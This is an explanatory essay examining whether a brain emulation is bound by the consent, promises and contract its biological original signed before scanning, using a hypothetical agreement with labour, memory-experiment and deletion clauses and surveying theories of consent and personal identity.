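# Whether a scanned person's prior consent binds their brain emulation

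## Brain emulation and the agreements signed before a scan

A brain emulation is a computer model of a particular person's brain, detailed enough to think, remember and act as that person would. No one has yet emulated a human brain. The first volunteer will probably sign an agreement beforehand covering how long the emulation will work and for whom, what researchers may do to it, and when its operators may permanently switch it off. A pre-scan agreement is any such consent, promise, contract or directive that the original, meaning the biological person who is scanned, gives before the scan. The difficulty arises if the emulation, once running, remembers signing the agreement but refuses to follow it.

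The argument that a prior agreement binds an emulation that now refuses needs three premises. The first is that the emulation is the party who agreed, meaning the one who gave the agreement and whom others can hold to it. The second is that the agreement was valid when the original gave it. The third is that agreements of that kind hold against a present refusal. Someone who rejects any one of these premises can accept the other two and still conclude that the emulation is free to refuse.

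### How scanning and running a brain would work

The modern discussion starts with *Whole brain emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), a roadmap that grew out of a 2007 workshop at the Future of Humanity Institute. Researchers still use its distinction between simulating a brain and emulating it. A simulation matches what a brain does, and an emulation does so by reproducing, at some chosen level of detail, the internal causes of that behavior. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with a language model trained on a person's diary. Asked about a childhood memory missing from the diary, the model would most likely make one up, whereas an emulation would retrieve the memory or report that it had none.

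That difference matters a good deal for agreements. A diary model produces the sentence "I remember signing" because it has learned how its author writes, while an emulation, if the scan worked, produces it for the reasons the original person would have had.

Zanichelli and colleagues divide the work into three stages. While the subject is alive, researchers record the activity of its neurons, because a wiring map cannot show how strongly or how often each one fires. After death, they fix the brain chemically, cut it into slices often only tens of nanometres thick, and photograph the slices under an electron microscope. Software traces each neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. The result is a connectome, a map of the connections between neurons. In the last stage, programmers turn the map into a working model by giving each neuron an equation and each connection a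 strength. They adjust these until the model reproduces the earlier recordings, and attach the model to a simulated or robotic body so that it can sense and move.

An emulation might not remember the agreement signed before the scan, or might remember different terms, because information can be lost in scanning and reconstruction. *Можно ли запустить мозг по карте его связей?* (2026), in the Russian science newspaper Троицкий вариант — Наука, points out that a connectome does not record how strong the signal is at a contact between neurons or how that contact changes with learning. In the fly model it describes, every neuron has the same firing threshold and time constants because nobody can measure these cell by cell. In a human emulation, gaps like this would leave out details particular to the person. Linssen and Koene (2025), in *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity” Tradeoffs in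 Whole-Brain Emulation*, note that if synapses hold memories, connections lost in reconstruction could erase or distort them, leaving the emulation with something like retrograde amnesia.

### Destructive, non-destructive and delayed scans

Every current method of mapping a whole nervous system down to the synapse destroys the tissue it records. Scanning a person this way would leave an emulation but no original. Because existing research points towards destructive scanning, it is the natural default for considering pre-scan agreements.

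A non-destructive scan, which would leave the original alive, is much more speculative. Hospital brain imaging covers the whole living brain but cannot distinguish single neurons, while implanted electrodes can distinguish them but reach only small samples. Zanichelli and colleagues expect recording whole mammalian brains at single-neuron resolution to remain extremely difficult for the foreseeable future, and even a perfect recording of activity would not map the wiring. The case is still worth considering because it separates two questions that a destructive scan combines, namely whether the emulation took over the original's obligations and whether anyone else is left to bear them.

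In a delayed scan, technicians preserve the brain by cold, chemical fixation or both, so that others can scan it later, when they have the means. Practitioners call the preservation step biostasis. As far as McKenzie, Cerullo and colleagues (2025) are aware, present law allows it to begin only after a doctor has pronounced legal death. Their paper, *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis*, reports a survey of 22 people who work in the field. Respondents rated emulation as the proposed revival method most likely to arrive first for brains preserved with present techniques, though they disagreed about whether it would count as revival. The sample is small, fewer than half of those invited replied, and McKenzie and colleagues expect practitioners to be more hopeful than other scientists.

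Someone who signs today might have an emulation that wakes many decades later. By then, the company that signed the contract may have dissolved or sold its assets, and the work described in the contract may no longer exist. If the emulation refuses, it is rejecting terms that the original person agreed to in very different circumstances.

### The state of the technology in 2025 and 2026

Complete wiring maps exist only for very small animals. The first was of the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons. In 2024 the FlyWire consortium finished mapping the brain of an adult female fruit fly, with 139,255 neurons and about 50 million connections. Two larger fly maps appeared in journals in 2026. According to Business News This Week's *Researchers Publish First Complete Connectome of Fruit Fly Brain and ‘Spinal Cord’*, a team led from Harvard Medical School and Princeton published one in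 June that joins the brain to the nerve cord, the fly's counterpart of a spinal cord. In September another group published a map of a male's brain and nerve cord, with more than 166,000 neurons. According to Live Science's *New map of a male fly central nervous system*, the researchers want to map small fish next, and eventually mice and humans.

Researchers have reconstructed only small pieces of mammalian brain. The largest densely reconstructed piece of mouse brain in the 2025 survey by Zanichelli and colleagues is one cubic millimetre of visual cortex, which contains about 120,000 of the mouse brain's roughly 70 million neurons. The largest human sample is also about a cubic millimetre, and people had fully checked only 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons.

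Emulating a brain is difficult even with a map of it, as an episode in March 2026 showed. The startup Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fly that walks, grooms itself and eats, and its chief executive announced that the company had uploaded a fruit fly. The company's technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), describes something much more modest. The team connected an existing model of about 140,000 simplified neurons to an existing virtual body. A handful of the model's output neurons select a behaviour such as walking or grooming, and previously trained controllers in the body carry it out. The system largely lacks learning, hormones and internal states such as hunger. Preserving Hope's *No, we haven’t uploaded a fly yet* argues that replacing the brain model with a short script (groom if there is dust, feed if there is sugar, otherwise walk) would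 produce much the same video.

The criticism most relevant to agreements came from the Carboncopies Foundation, which wants emulation to succeed and to which Linssen and Koene both belong. Its *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* proposes, among other tests, that an upload should carry the specific memories or connection strengths of one individual. Otherwise it is a generic model. Even a lifelike generic model of a human brain would have no earlier self who signed anything, so it would make no sense to ask whether a past agreement binds it.

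Forecasts for emulating a human brain run to decades. In Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*, Maximilian Schons, who co-wrote the 2025 survey, says it is plausible that his readers will live to see a human brain running on a computer, probably within the next few decades but not the next few years. He thinks that better microscopy, protein labels and automated tracing have made a full map of a mouse brain possible in about five years for $100 million. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust had put the cost of human proofreading alone at $7 billion or more. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reports that Eon has a faster schedule and means to emulate a mouse brain within two years. That looks very optimistic, because little of the mouse brain has been mapped and little of the fly's behaviour came from its brain model.

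### Ana's agreement

Suppose that Ana signs one agreement with a company that scans brains. It has three clauses.

- Under the labour clause, she works for the company for ten subjective years after the scan and repays the $2 million cost of scanning from her wages.
- Under the experiments clause, she accepts trials in which researchers pause her and alter her memory.
- Under the deletion clause, the company erases her when the project ends.

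A subjective year is a year as the emulation experiences it. On a machine that runs ten times faster than a biological brain, the emulation would finish the term in one calendar year but experience ten years of work. Spread evenly, the debt comes to $200,000 per subjective year before interest. Deletion means ending the emulation and destroying the data needed to restart it, while a pause keeps that data.

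The $2 million figure is invented and optimistically low. Zanichelli and colleagues put the cost of reconstruction in recent fish projects at roughly $100 per neuron. At that rate, mapping a human brain, with about 86 billion neurons, would cost more than $8 trillion, so Ana's contract is set after a roughly four-millionfold fall in price.

An agreement signed before a scan could plausibly include clauses on debt, experiments and shutdown. If a loan pays for the scan, the emulation's future earnings are the obvious security. Researchers would have scientific reasons to interfere with a running emulation, since Zanichelli and colleagues want developers to test models by their responses to controlled disturbances as well as by their ordinary behaviour. Computers also cost money to run, so an operator whose project has finished would have a reason to reclaim the machine.

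The emulation wakes and understands where it is and what the company wants. It remembers reading and signing the agreement, but it refuses all three clauses.

Although one signature covers all the clauses, they differ in some ways. The experiments clause is largely a permission, which people can normally withdraw, while the labour clause contains a promise, which the person who made it cannot normally cancel alone. The clauses also differ in whether the company could make up for enforcing them wrongly. It could repay the emulation for years of labour, at least in money, and might be able to restore an altered memory from a stored copy, but after deletion there would be nobody left to compensate. So whether prior consent binds the emulation may well depend on the clause.

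It may also depend on who else exists after the scan, and the example comes in three variants.

In the first case, the scan destroys the original. Only the emulation remembers being Ana, and if the agreement does not bind the emulation, the company can hold nobody to it except perhaps Ana's estate. The company's complaint is most sympathetic here, because it spent $2 million relying on a signature, and the only one left who could be the signer now disowns it.

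In the second variant, the original survives the scan. Ana goes home, still owning her house and bound by her other contracts, while the emulation wakes in the company's data centre with the same memory of signing. Ana is undisputedly a party to the agreement, but the emulation is the one who would do the work, undergo the trials or face erasure. Ana may insist that the company go ahead. If her insistence counts at all against the emulation's refusal, one living person is controlling the labour and life of another being who objects.

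In the third, the company starts two emulations from one scan. Copying was part of what first made the idea interesting, and Sandberg and Bostrom already wrote of copyable brains and backup copies. Both emulations remember signing equally clearly and for the same reason. But Ana agreed to ten years of work and one debt. If the agreement binds each emulation in full, the company gets twenty years of labour and could collect $4 million for a scan that cost it $2 million. If the emulations split the work and the debt, someone has to decide how, and the agreement gives no guidance. One emulation might also accept the terms while the other refuses.

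### What the example assumes

All three variants assume that the emulation is conscious, has the moral status of a person, and has capacity, meaning it can understand, weigh and communicate a decision when one is needed. None of this is established. Zanichelli and colleagues leave consciousness out of their survey. Linssen and Koene think an emulation would have experiences and potentially a claim to human rights, but they adopt the feasibility of emulation as an axiom and set aside the disputes about consciousness and identity. Carboncopies Foundation's *Ethics Framework* lists moral status among the questions people must answer before the technology matures.

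Without these assumptions, there would be little left to ask. If the emulation is not conscious, its refusal is program output, and the agreement is a set of instructions about equipment. The company might still owe something to Ana or her heirs, who could care what happens to a file containing her memories, but deleting the file would not wrong the emulation. If the emulation is conscious but has only the moral status of a laboratory mouse, limits on cruelty would protect it. Its agreement would be irrelevant, because researchers do not ask mice for consent or hold them to contracts.

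An emulation that woke confused and without the capacity to decide, perhaps because of errors in the scan, could still suffer and could still be a person. Somebody would have to make decisions on its behalf, and Ana's earlier instructions would be a natural guide, much as they are for a patient who can no longer decide. The hard conflict, between Ana's earlier decision and a competent decision made now, arises only if the emulation can decide for itself. This is also why the example gives it a clear memory of signing, so that it cannot claim to have forgotten the terms or never known them.

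The example leaves open whether the emulation is Ana. It has her memories and presumably her character, and in the first variant nobody else does. Whether that makes it the person who signed depends on what makes someone the same person over time. The practitioners McKenzie and colleagues surveyed disagreed about this even in their own work.

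## Consent, promise, contract and advance directive

Even if everyone agreed that the emulation is Ana, it would still matter what kind of commitment she made. Her clauses involve consent, promise, contract and advance directive, which work differently when someone has a change of mind.

### The four instruments

Consent is permission that makes otherwise wrongful treatment allowable. Sun (2025), in *Can Consent be Irrevocable?*, gives the example of a haircut, which would wrong the customer without their consent. Someone who consents waives a right and so releases another person from a duty, as Dougherty (2013) explains in *Fickle consent*. The hairdresser gains no claim over the customer and must stop if the customer objects halfway through.

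A promise gives another person a right and puts the promisor under a duty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Promises* (2008) points out that we owe this duty only to the people we have promised, whereas we owe everyone a duty not to harm them. It cites the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, who thought that the person receiving a promise gains a "temporary authority or sovereignty" over what the promisor does in that matter. If Alfred promises to help a friend move house, the friend can release him from the promise, but Alfred cannot release himself by announcing the night before that he takes it back.

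A contract is an agreement that courts will enforce. *When Suicide is not a Self-Killing* (Dowie, 2024) lists its basic elements as an offer, an acceptance and consideration, meaning that each side gives something in exchange. Contracts usually contain promises, but judges interpret them by what the parties' words and conduct reasonably conveyed, not by what either party privately had in mind. *Consent and Disagreement* (Bagchi, 2023) gives a harsh example. In 2019, Christopher Martorella agreed to buy a property without making the purchase conditional on financing. The pandemic delayed his mortgage, his wife was hospitalized with COVID-19, and he missed the closing date. He had never thought of his obligation as unconditional, but a Massachusetts court sided with the sellers, and he lost a deposit of more than $180,000.

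An advance directive is an instruction that a person gives while they have capacity, for others to follow once they have lost it. In England and Wales, the *Mental Capacity Act 2005* gives legal force to one kind, the advance decision to refuse treatment. According to the *Mental Capacity Act 2005 Explanatory Notes* (2005), the person must be at least 18, have capacity when they make the decision and specify the treatment they are refusing, though they can use everyday words. They can cancel the decision while they still have capacity, and need not do so in writing.

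| Instrument | Can the giver withdraw it? | Does someone else gain a claim on the giver? | Does it operate while the giver has capacity? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consent | Normally yes | No | Yes |
| Promise | No, though the person who received it can release the giver | Yes, a moral claim | Yes |
| Contract | Only as its terms or the law allow | Yes, a legal claim | Yes |
| Advance directive | Yes, while the giver has capacity | No | No |

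The last row is disputable. Dowie argues that advance directives are themselves contractual, because doctors offer care, patients accept it, and doctors receive payment and professional standing in return. Even if that is right, the doctor owes the obligation to the patient. Dowie's argument is about honouring the directive after the patient has lost capacity, and it would not justify holding a competent patient to instructions they had cancelled.

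### Which instrument each of Ana's clauses is

The experiments clause is consent, because Ana does not promise to do anything herself. The company could try to strengthen the clause by having her promise never to withdraw her consent. Dougherty thinks people can make such promises. But if someone breaks one by refusing, others still have to respect the refusal. A broken promise would give the company a grievance but not permission to continue the experiments.

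Ana's promise in the labour clause is also part of a contract. The company offers a scan, Ana accepts, and each side gives something in exchange. By the time the emulation refuses, the company has already done its part.

Whether the deletion clause is consent or an advance directive depends on its wording. As it stands, the company erases Ana when the project ends, whatever state she is in. This is most naturally advance consent to something that would otherwise be killing. If the clause instead told the company to erase the emulation only after it had permanently lost the capacity to decide, it would be an advance directive. The wording makes little difference to the emulation in the example because it still has that capacity. It could withdraw the consent, and the directive would not yet apply.

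The company might answer that the person agreed to deletion in return for the scan, since it offered the scan on the understanding that it would get its computers back. That would make the clause a promise to accept deletion. But such a promise would be a promise not to withdraw consent, so Dougherty's point about the experiments clause would apply here too.

### When an agreement is valid

Consent usually requires that a person has enough information, acts voluntarily and has capacity. How much information is enough depends on what is at stake. Bagchi contrasts lending a neighbour a rake, which needs hardly any thought, with a decision that could lead to someone losing their home. Her other example is a patient who knows that a surgeon will remove their liver but has no idea what living without one would involve. That patient has not meaningfully consented, even though they could describe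 the operation correctly.

Contracts generally require less understanding than informed consent, because judges look at outward signs of agreement. Suppose Ana reads the pages about work and wages carefully but skims the appendix on memory trials. Her signature may well form a contract covering the whole document. It is much less likely to count as informed consent to having her memory altered, so it might be valid for the clauses on work but not for those on memory trials.

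Consent can also be valid when it is given and still be revocable later. Sun gives the example of someone who tries on a dress and agrees to wear it, unaltered, to a gala in a year. They may know everything about the dress, but not how their body or taste will change. Sun concludes that people rarely know enough about their future selves to give irrevocable consent. Their original consent is still valid until they revoke it. By this reasoning, Ana could have given valid consent to the experiments, and the emulation could still revoke it.

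### Why people can withdraw consent but not a promise

Dougherty does not think autonomy explains why people can withdraw consent. People should control what happens to their own bodies, but in his view this does not show that others must follow their present wishes over their past decisions, because the past decisions are also their own. If Alfred agreed last week to have his ear pierced but has lost his nerve today, a friend who pierced it anyway would still be acting on Alfred's decision.

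Dougherty rejects another explanation, that the earlier self is, morally speaking, a separate party who cannot speak for the present one. If Alfred's earlier self could not consent for him, it could not make promises for him either, and nobody would ever have to keep their word. People can ordinarily refuse what they earlier consented to without having become someone else, so the emulation's ability to refuse experiments need not depend on its being a different person from Ana.

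Dougherty's own explanation compares two general rules. Under one, a person's present refusal overrides their earlier consent. Under the other, consent is permanent once given, like a promise. He thinks the first rule serves people better, for two reasons.

- It is more flexible. People learn things, their values change, and they sometimes give permission foolishly. Mistakenly letting others have permanent access to one's body is usually worse than missing out on something one would have been glad of.
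- It is easier to follow. A person who is about to touch someone can simply ask them. Relying on earlier consent means relying on memories of what they said and on what conditions.

Promises then provide rigidity where other people need to plan. Dougherty admits that the argument from flexibility may not be decisive by itself, and he leaves open whether morality requires following the most useful rules. His explanation does at least account for both halves of the puzzle, unlike the simpler ones.

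Ana's agreement is in writing, so nobody has to rely on memory to know what she accepted. This makes the second reason much weaker in her case, but the first becomes stronger. Dougherty notes that a patient who has second thoughts before surgery will probably not turn up. An emulation that runs on the company's computer cannot stay away, so a rule that made consent permanent would be especially dangerous for it.

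Dougherty makes an exception for some contracts. He thinks the case for holding people to a contract is good when the other side has relied heavily on it and the person has little to lose by keeping it, as when a landlord has let a flat for a fixed term. The labour clause meets only the first condition, because the company has spent $2 million but the emulation stands to lose ten years. Dougherty also says we refuse to allow indentured servitude because flexibility over one's own person matters so much, which suggests he would side with the emulation.

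### The argument that prior agreement binds

With the instruments separated, the three premises of the company's case can take a more exact form:

1. The emulation is the party who agreed, or has taken over that party's undertakings.
2. The agreement was valid when the original gave it.
3. An agreement of that kind holds against the party's present refusal, made with capacity.

Therefore, the agreement binds the emulation.

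The second half of premise 1 covers the possibility that the emulation is a new person who nevertheless acquired Ana's duties, somewhat as one company can take over another's contracts. The mention of capacity in premise 3 excludes emulations that wake too confused to decide, as well as the arrangements some psychiatric patients make to have their own refusals overridden during a future illness.

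Premise 1 can fail on its own in the variant where Ana survives the scan. She may have signed freely and with full information, and her promise to work may well bind her even if she later becomes reluctant. But if the emulation is a different person who only remembers signing, and nothing has transferred Ana's duties to it, it owes the company nothing. Dowie, who wants advance directives to stay in force, accepts that a contract may not bind if the person who made it is not the person to whom it applies.

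Now suppose that the emulation is certainly Ana and a valid promise to work stays binding even if the person later refuses, but that the company hid reports that earlier emulations found the work unbearable. Premise 2 fails, because Ana never validly agreed.

Premise 3 can fail even in an ordinary drug trial. A volunteer is the same person who signed the consent form last month, and she understood it and signed without pressure, but she can still leave the trial.

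So proving that the emulation is Ana would not settle whether it must comply. The proof would hardly matter for the experiments clause. If the emulation is Ana, its refusal withdraws her consent. If it is someone else, it never consented, and one competent adult cannot consent on behalf of another. The same reasoning applies to the deletion clause, whether that clause is a consent or a directive. Identity matters mainly for the labour clause, because there Ana made a commitment she could not cancel alone.

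Not everyone accepts that a competent refusal always defeats earlier consent. Dougherty discusses the philosopher Andy Egan's variation on the story of Odysseus, who has his sailors tie him to the mast so that the sirens' song cannot lure him away. In Egan's version, the song temporarily changes what Odysseus wants but leaves his reasoning intact, and he calmly asks the sailors to untie him. Dougherty thinks keeping him tied up would amount to kidnapping, but when he asked the audience at a philosophy conference, they voted 27 to 10 that it was permissible for the sailors to do so.

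A poll is weak evidence about what is right, but it suggests that premise 3 is not obviously false even for consent. The emulation's case resembles Ana's, since waking up in a data centre could plausibly change what someone wants without making them irrational. Odysseus's case differs in an important way, because he will sail out of earshot and be glad that nobody listened to him, whereas the emulation has no former life to return to and could not be glad after being deleted.

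Sun takes the opposite view to the audience and goes further than Dougherty. She discusses a woman who asked her boyfriend to push her off a cliff on a rope swing if she was too scared to jump. At the edge she repeatedly told him not to, but he pushed her anyway, and afterwards she was pleased. Sun thinks he wronged her, because even a frightened person keeps the power to protect their body. She limits this claim to bodily consent and accepts that some consent about property, such as a gift, is irrevocable. The company might therefore claim that the emulation is only data on its machine. But Sun values the body as the point where a person's experience meets the rest of the world, and for a conscious emulation that point would be the running model and any body the company has attached to it.

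### Three senses of "binds"

The claim that an agreement binds the emulation might mean that the emulation has a moral duty to comply, that others are permitted to force it to comply, or that it is liable to pay if it does not. People often confuse these claims.

Heir (2025), in *Promises and Consent*, distinguishes having a duty from others being permitted to force you to fulfill it. In the paper's example, a friend promises to stay for dinner until ten o'clock but gets up to leave at nine. Although she is breaking her promise, her host may not lock the door. He has a claim to her company, but only her consent could permit him to keep her there.

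Liability to pay is also different from a moral duty to do what one promised. Heir notes that courts rarely order specific performance, which would make people do what they promised, and usually make them pay instead. Martorella lost his deposit, but nobody forced him to buy the property. Few people would say he acted wrongly by missing the date while his wife was in hospital, so he may have had to pay without having had a moral duty to go ahead. People also commonly have a moral duty without being liable to pay. Alfred has a duty to help his friend move house, though no court would award the friend damages if he stayed in bed.

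Even the moral duty is rarely absolute. Heir imagines that Ryan unconditionally promises Emily a kidney and then changes his mind. He arguably does not have to donate it, but he might owe her something else that serves the same purpose, such as looking after her when she has a transplant. Heir also observes that most promises have unspoken conditions. Someone who has promised to mow a neighbour's lawn cannot skip it to read a book, but can if their child falls ill. If the labour clause creates a duty at all, the emulation's reasons for refusing would matter similarly. An emulation that finds the work dull would have a weaker excuse than one that finds its whole existence hard to endure.

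At most, the company can argue that the labour clause gives the emulation a duty to work or a liability to pay. Neither would entitle the company to force the emulation to work, or to restart it from an earlier copy each time it refused. This limit matters more for an emulation than for a human employee because the company already controls the machine and could use force without going to court.

The other two clauses are of little use to the company unless they permit force. A duty to undergo memory trials would not let researchers begin them over the emulation's objection, and damages for refusing deletion would at most cover the cost of the computer. Even if the emulation owed only money, it might have to do the work after all, because an emulation that wakes with no property could pay only out of its wages.

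## Whether the emulation is the person who agreed

Any duty to work or debt of $2 million that the labour clause creates is Ana's. The company can demand either from the emulation only if the emulation is Ana or has somehow taken over her obligations. Sharing her memories and character is not enough. In *Mind Uploading*, Chalmers (2014) imagines a twin who matches him molecule for molecule. The twin is qualitatively identical to him (exactly alike) but not numerically identical (the same person), because killing Chalmers would not kill the twin. A debtor's perfect twin does not owe the debt, so unless the emulation has taken over Ana's obligations, the company's claim depends on the emulation being numerically identical to her.

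Philosophers disagree about what makes someone numerically the same person over time. Chalmers cites a 2009 survey of 931 professional philosophers, in which 34% accepted or leaned towards a psychological account, 17% a biological one, and 12% the view that identity is some further fact. The survey also included a question about a machine that destroys a person and builds a duplicate from new matter, though none about emulation. Of those surveyed, 38% leaned towards saying that the person survives and 31% that the person dies.

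### Psychological continuity and the problem of copies

On the psychological account, a later person is the same as an earlier one if their mental states resemble the earlier person's and depend on them in the right causal way, much as your beliefs today depend on yesterday's. If the scan destroys Ana and one conscious emulation wakes, people who hold this account will usually conclude that the emulation is Ana, because its mental states, including its memory of signing, come from hers.

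Starting two emulations of Ana causes what Olson, in *The Central Dogma Of Transhumanism*, calls the branching problem. Both emulations came from Ana in the same way, so if either of them is Ana, both are. But if both were Ana, they would be one person, and they are two, since the company could pause one while the other worked. The same contradiction arises if Ana survives the scan, because the woman who goes home is also psychologically continuous with the woman who signed.

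The usual fix is a no-branching condition, under which a later person is Ana only if they are psychologically continuous with her and nobody else is at the same time. This removes the contradiction, but it makes Ana's obligations depend on events that have nothing to do with her or her emulation.

Suppose technicians in Boston start an emulation that remembers signing and owes the company ten years of work. Now suppose that a subcontractor in Singapore also starts an emulation from a backup at the same moment. Under the no-branching condition, neither emulation is Ana. Both are new people with false memories of signing, and neither owes the company anything unless Ana's duties can pass to someone new. The Boston emulation has the same thoughts on the same hardware in both cases, and it may never learn about the one in Singapore.

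Olson objects that nobody can explain why a second upload, which has no effect on the first, should prevent the first from preserving the person. The condition would also create strange incentives in a commercial setting. A rival firm could cancel Ana's debt by running a stolen copy of her scan, and the company would have a reason to destroy its backups, including those it might need to repair damage from a memory trial.

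If the scan leaves Ana's body alive, the condition implies that it still ends her existence, even if it is painless. The woman at home and the emulation are both continuous with the signer, so neither is Ana. The woman at home would therefore not own Ana's house or be party to any of her contracts, including the one with the labour clause. Olson adds that, for all he knows, Martians could be copying his brain as he writes, in which case he would stop existing mid-sentence and nobody would notice.

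Someone could amend the condition so that the survivor with the original body always remains Ana. That gives the natural answer, but Olson finds it arbitrary. People who think Ana can move into a computer already accept that she can survive without her body, so they need to explain why her body matters when there is a copy.

### The closest continuer

Under Robert Nozick's closest-continuer theory, Ana survives as whoever is most closely related to her afterwards, provided that the relation is close enough. Whether an emulation is Ana can therefore depend on who else exists. As Chalmers applies theories of this type, the emulation is the closest continuer after a destructive scan, but the biological person is closer after a non-destructive one. If two emulations were equally close, neither would be the closest, so neither would be Ana.

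These verdicts fit ordinary thinking about contracts fairly well, at least when Ana survives, because the debt stays with the woman who signed. But Chalmers notes that some people find it unacceptable for a person's survival to depend on what else exists. Suppose Ana goes home after the scan and dies in a car crash a week later. If the emulation then becomes her closest continuer, it takes on her ten-year debt because of the crash. If it does not, the theory needs a rule about how soon after the scan Ana must die for the emulation to continue her, and any particular deadline looks arbitrary.

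### Views on which nobody moves into a computer

Olson thinks the puzzles about copies arise from the mistaken idea that a person can travel as information. He takes people to be material things, most likely animals. A material thing can replace all its parts over time, but not all at once, so it cannot be sent as information, just as a stone or a dog cannot be sent by telegraph. A scan may leave Ana's body unharmed, damaged or destroyed, but her body does not turn into data and reappear on a server. The same is true if she is a brain rather than a whole animal.

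So the emulation is not Ana in any of the three variants. If the scan destroyed her, she is dead, and the company can at most make a claim against her estate. If she survived, she is the one who is party to the agreement, not the emulation. The emulation's memory of signing may be vivid and accurate about what happened in the room, but it is a memory of something Ana did.

For anyone attracted to psychological accounts, this view gives too little weight to the mind. It also relies on the claim that we are animals or brains, which many philosophers reject.

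### Chalmers on surviving an upload

Chalmers sets out an argument on each side and is unsure which is right. The argument that a person does not survive uploading starts with a man called Dave, who is uploaded without his brain being destroyed. There is then a biological Dave and a digital one. It is natural to think that the biological one is Dave and keeps his possessions and friends, so the digital one is not Dave. The digital one is created in much the same way whether or not the original brain is destroyed. If it is not Dave when the brain is left intact, it is hard to see how destroying the brain could turn it into him.

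To argue that a person can survive uploading, Chalmers imagines surgeons replacing 1% of Dave's brain each month with circuits that do the same job. After one month he is still Dave, and no later month seems to make the difference between life and death, so he is still Dave after 100 months, when his brain is fully artificial. Chalmers then imagines the same process taking hours, minutes or seconds. If Dave survives in each case, he should also survive having his whole brain replaced at once.

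Chalmers leans towards the view that a person survives uploading, but he would hesitate before undergoing a destructive upload. He is much more confident that a person would survive gradual replacement, especially if they stayed conscious throughout. This weakens the company's case, because none of the foreseeable scanning methods is gradual.

Wiley and Koene (2016), in *The Fallacy of Favoring Gradual Replacement Mind Uploading Over Scan-and-Copy*, argue that gradual replacement and scan-and-copy are equivalent in whether they preserve personal identity. To connect the two, they use the intermediate case of instant replacement, in which artificial neurons replace all the biological ones at once.

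- Instant replacement differs from scanning and copying mainly in distance. But even in replacement, each neuron's job jumps to a device some tens of microns away. Wiley and Koene see no principled distance at which a person would stop being preserved.
- Gradual replacement differs from instant replacement in speed. Finishing in 100 days would already mean replacing about 10,000 neurons every second, and they see no principled speed at which a person would stop surviving.

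They stipulate that all the methods produce physically identical artificial brains. If so, they say, people who trust gradual replacement have no good reason to dismiss the result of a scan as a mere copy.

Weber, in *Selective Optimism about Mind-Uploading*, replies that the speed of replacement affects whether ordinary objects survive. A car can survive having its parts replaced one by one over the years, but if mechanics threw away every part overnight and built the same model from new ones, the owner would have a new car. Weber explains the difference by immanent causation, in which a thing's earlier states cause its later states from within. He thinks gradual replacement involves a great deal of this and sudden replacement little or none. A person could therefore reasonably expect to survive gradual replacement but not a scan.

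Weber's reply shows that Wiley and Koene's argument is incomplete, because a series of small differences can add up to a large one. But it does not show that Ana dies in the scan. That depends on whether people persist in the way cars do, which psychological theorists deny. The company could reasonably say that its claim to have Ana on its server is defensible, but not that anyone has established it.

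### Branching identity

Wiley and Koene would accept both emulations as Ana's successors. On their preferred view, a mind can split into several descendants "of equal primacy", so it does not matter which body is the original. This view gives the company the most signatories, because every emulation it starts continues the person who signed. But if Ana survives, equal primacy means she has no seniority over her emulation and cannot make decisions on its behalf.

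A defender of branching still has to avoid concluding that two people are one. Wiley and Koene compare a mind to a book, which can exist in many copies. Goldwater (2021) argues in *Uploads, Faxes, and You* that a person could survive being uploaded only if people are abstract, like novels. Every copy of a novel is equally the novel, whereas a copy of a painting is only a copy. Goldwater takes no position on whether people are abstract.

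Olson finds it impossible to take seriously the idea that a person is an abstract pattern, because people fall asleep, wake up and think, and abstract patterns do not change. The idea also causes a problem for agreements. Suppose one of Ana's two emulations accepts the labour clause and the other refuses it. If both are the same abstract Ana, she has accepted and refused at the same moment. A judge could resolve this only by treating the emulations as separate parties, and could then no longer hold that both are signatories because both are the same Ana.

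Olson thinks the best defence of uploading is a different theory, on which a person extends through time and is made of temporal parts, somewhat as a railway line is made of stretches of track. Two lines can share a stretch and then diverge. Similarly, if two emulations wake, there were always two people, who shared every moment until the scan. The theory avoids contradiction and implies that both people signed. But the company thought it was contracting with one person, and the number it actually contracted with depends on how many times it later runs the file.

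The table sets out the verdicts. It assumes that when the company starts two emulations, the scan has destroyed the original.

| View | The scan destroys Ana | Ana survives the scan | Two emulations wake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychological continuity alone | The emulation is Ana | Contradiction | Contradiction |
| Psychological continuity without branching | The emulation is Ana | Neither the woman at home nor the emulation is Ana | Neither is Ana |
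| Closest continuer | The emulation is Ana | The woman at home is Ana | Neither is Ana, because they tie |
| Branching identity | The emulation continues Ana | Both continue Ana equally | Both continue Ana equally |
| Temporal parts, if psychological links are enough | The emulation signed | Both signed | Both signed |
| Biological views | Ana is dead | The woman at home is Ana | Ana is dead |

The company's position is much stronger when it destroys the original and runs one copy than in either of the other variants. Even then, the company has to assume that biological views of personal identity are wrong.

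### Rothblatt's argument that one consent covers both

The entrepreneur Martine Rothblatt thinks the original's consent is enough. She writes about "mindclones", conscious software versions of people, each built from a file of information about the person's mind. In *Creating Ethical Beings Ethically*, an essay for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, she considers the objection that creating a mindclone is unethical because it cannot agree beforehand to be created. She suggests that a committee could consent on its behalf. She also argues that the mindclone and its biological original are the same person, so the original's request counts as the mindclone's consent.

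She compares mindcloning to plastic surgery. Nobody objects if a person authorises "one, two or twenty-two" operations that leave their face almost unrecognisable. A mindclone is likewise a change someone makes to themselves, although it happens outside the body and turns one instance of the person into two. She says people have a right to do as they please with their own bodies and minds, provided they do not ask a doctor to harm them without some benefit in return.

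Rothblatt expects the objection that the mindclone is the one who might suffer. She replies that its consciousness is an expansion of an existing one, so any pain or fear happens to someone who already existed and now spans a brain and a computer. She compares this to a painful education. She cried when she first read about certain atrocities, and doing so permanently changed her mind, but she knew what she was getting into. She adds that minds are always absorbing pieces of other people, an idea she takes from Douglas Hofstadter. She argues that if we are partly made of others, a mindclone copied almost entirely from one person must belong to that person. She accepts that the case would be different for a conscious program not based on anyone, because it would not extend an existing consciousness.

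The argument is most persuasive before the emulation wakes, when only one person exists and that person wants to go ahead. It is harder to defend when the original and the emulation disagree. Suppose Ana survives the scan and tells the company to begin the memory trials, while the emulation tells it to stop. Even if they are one person, the company needs to know whose current wishes to follow.

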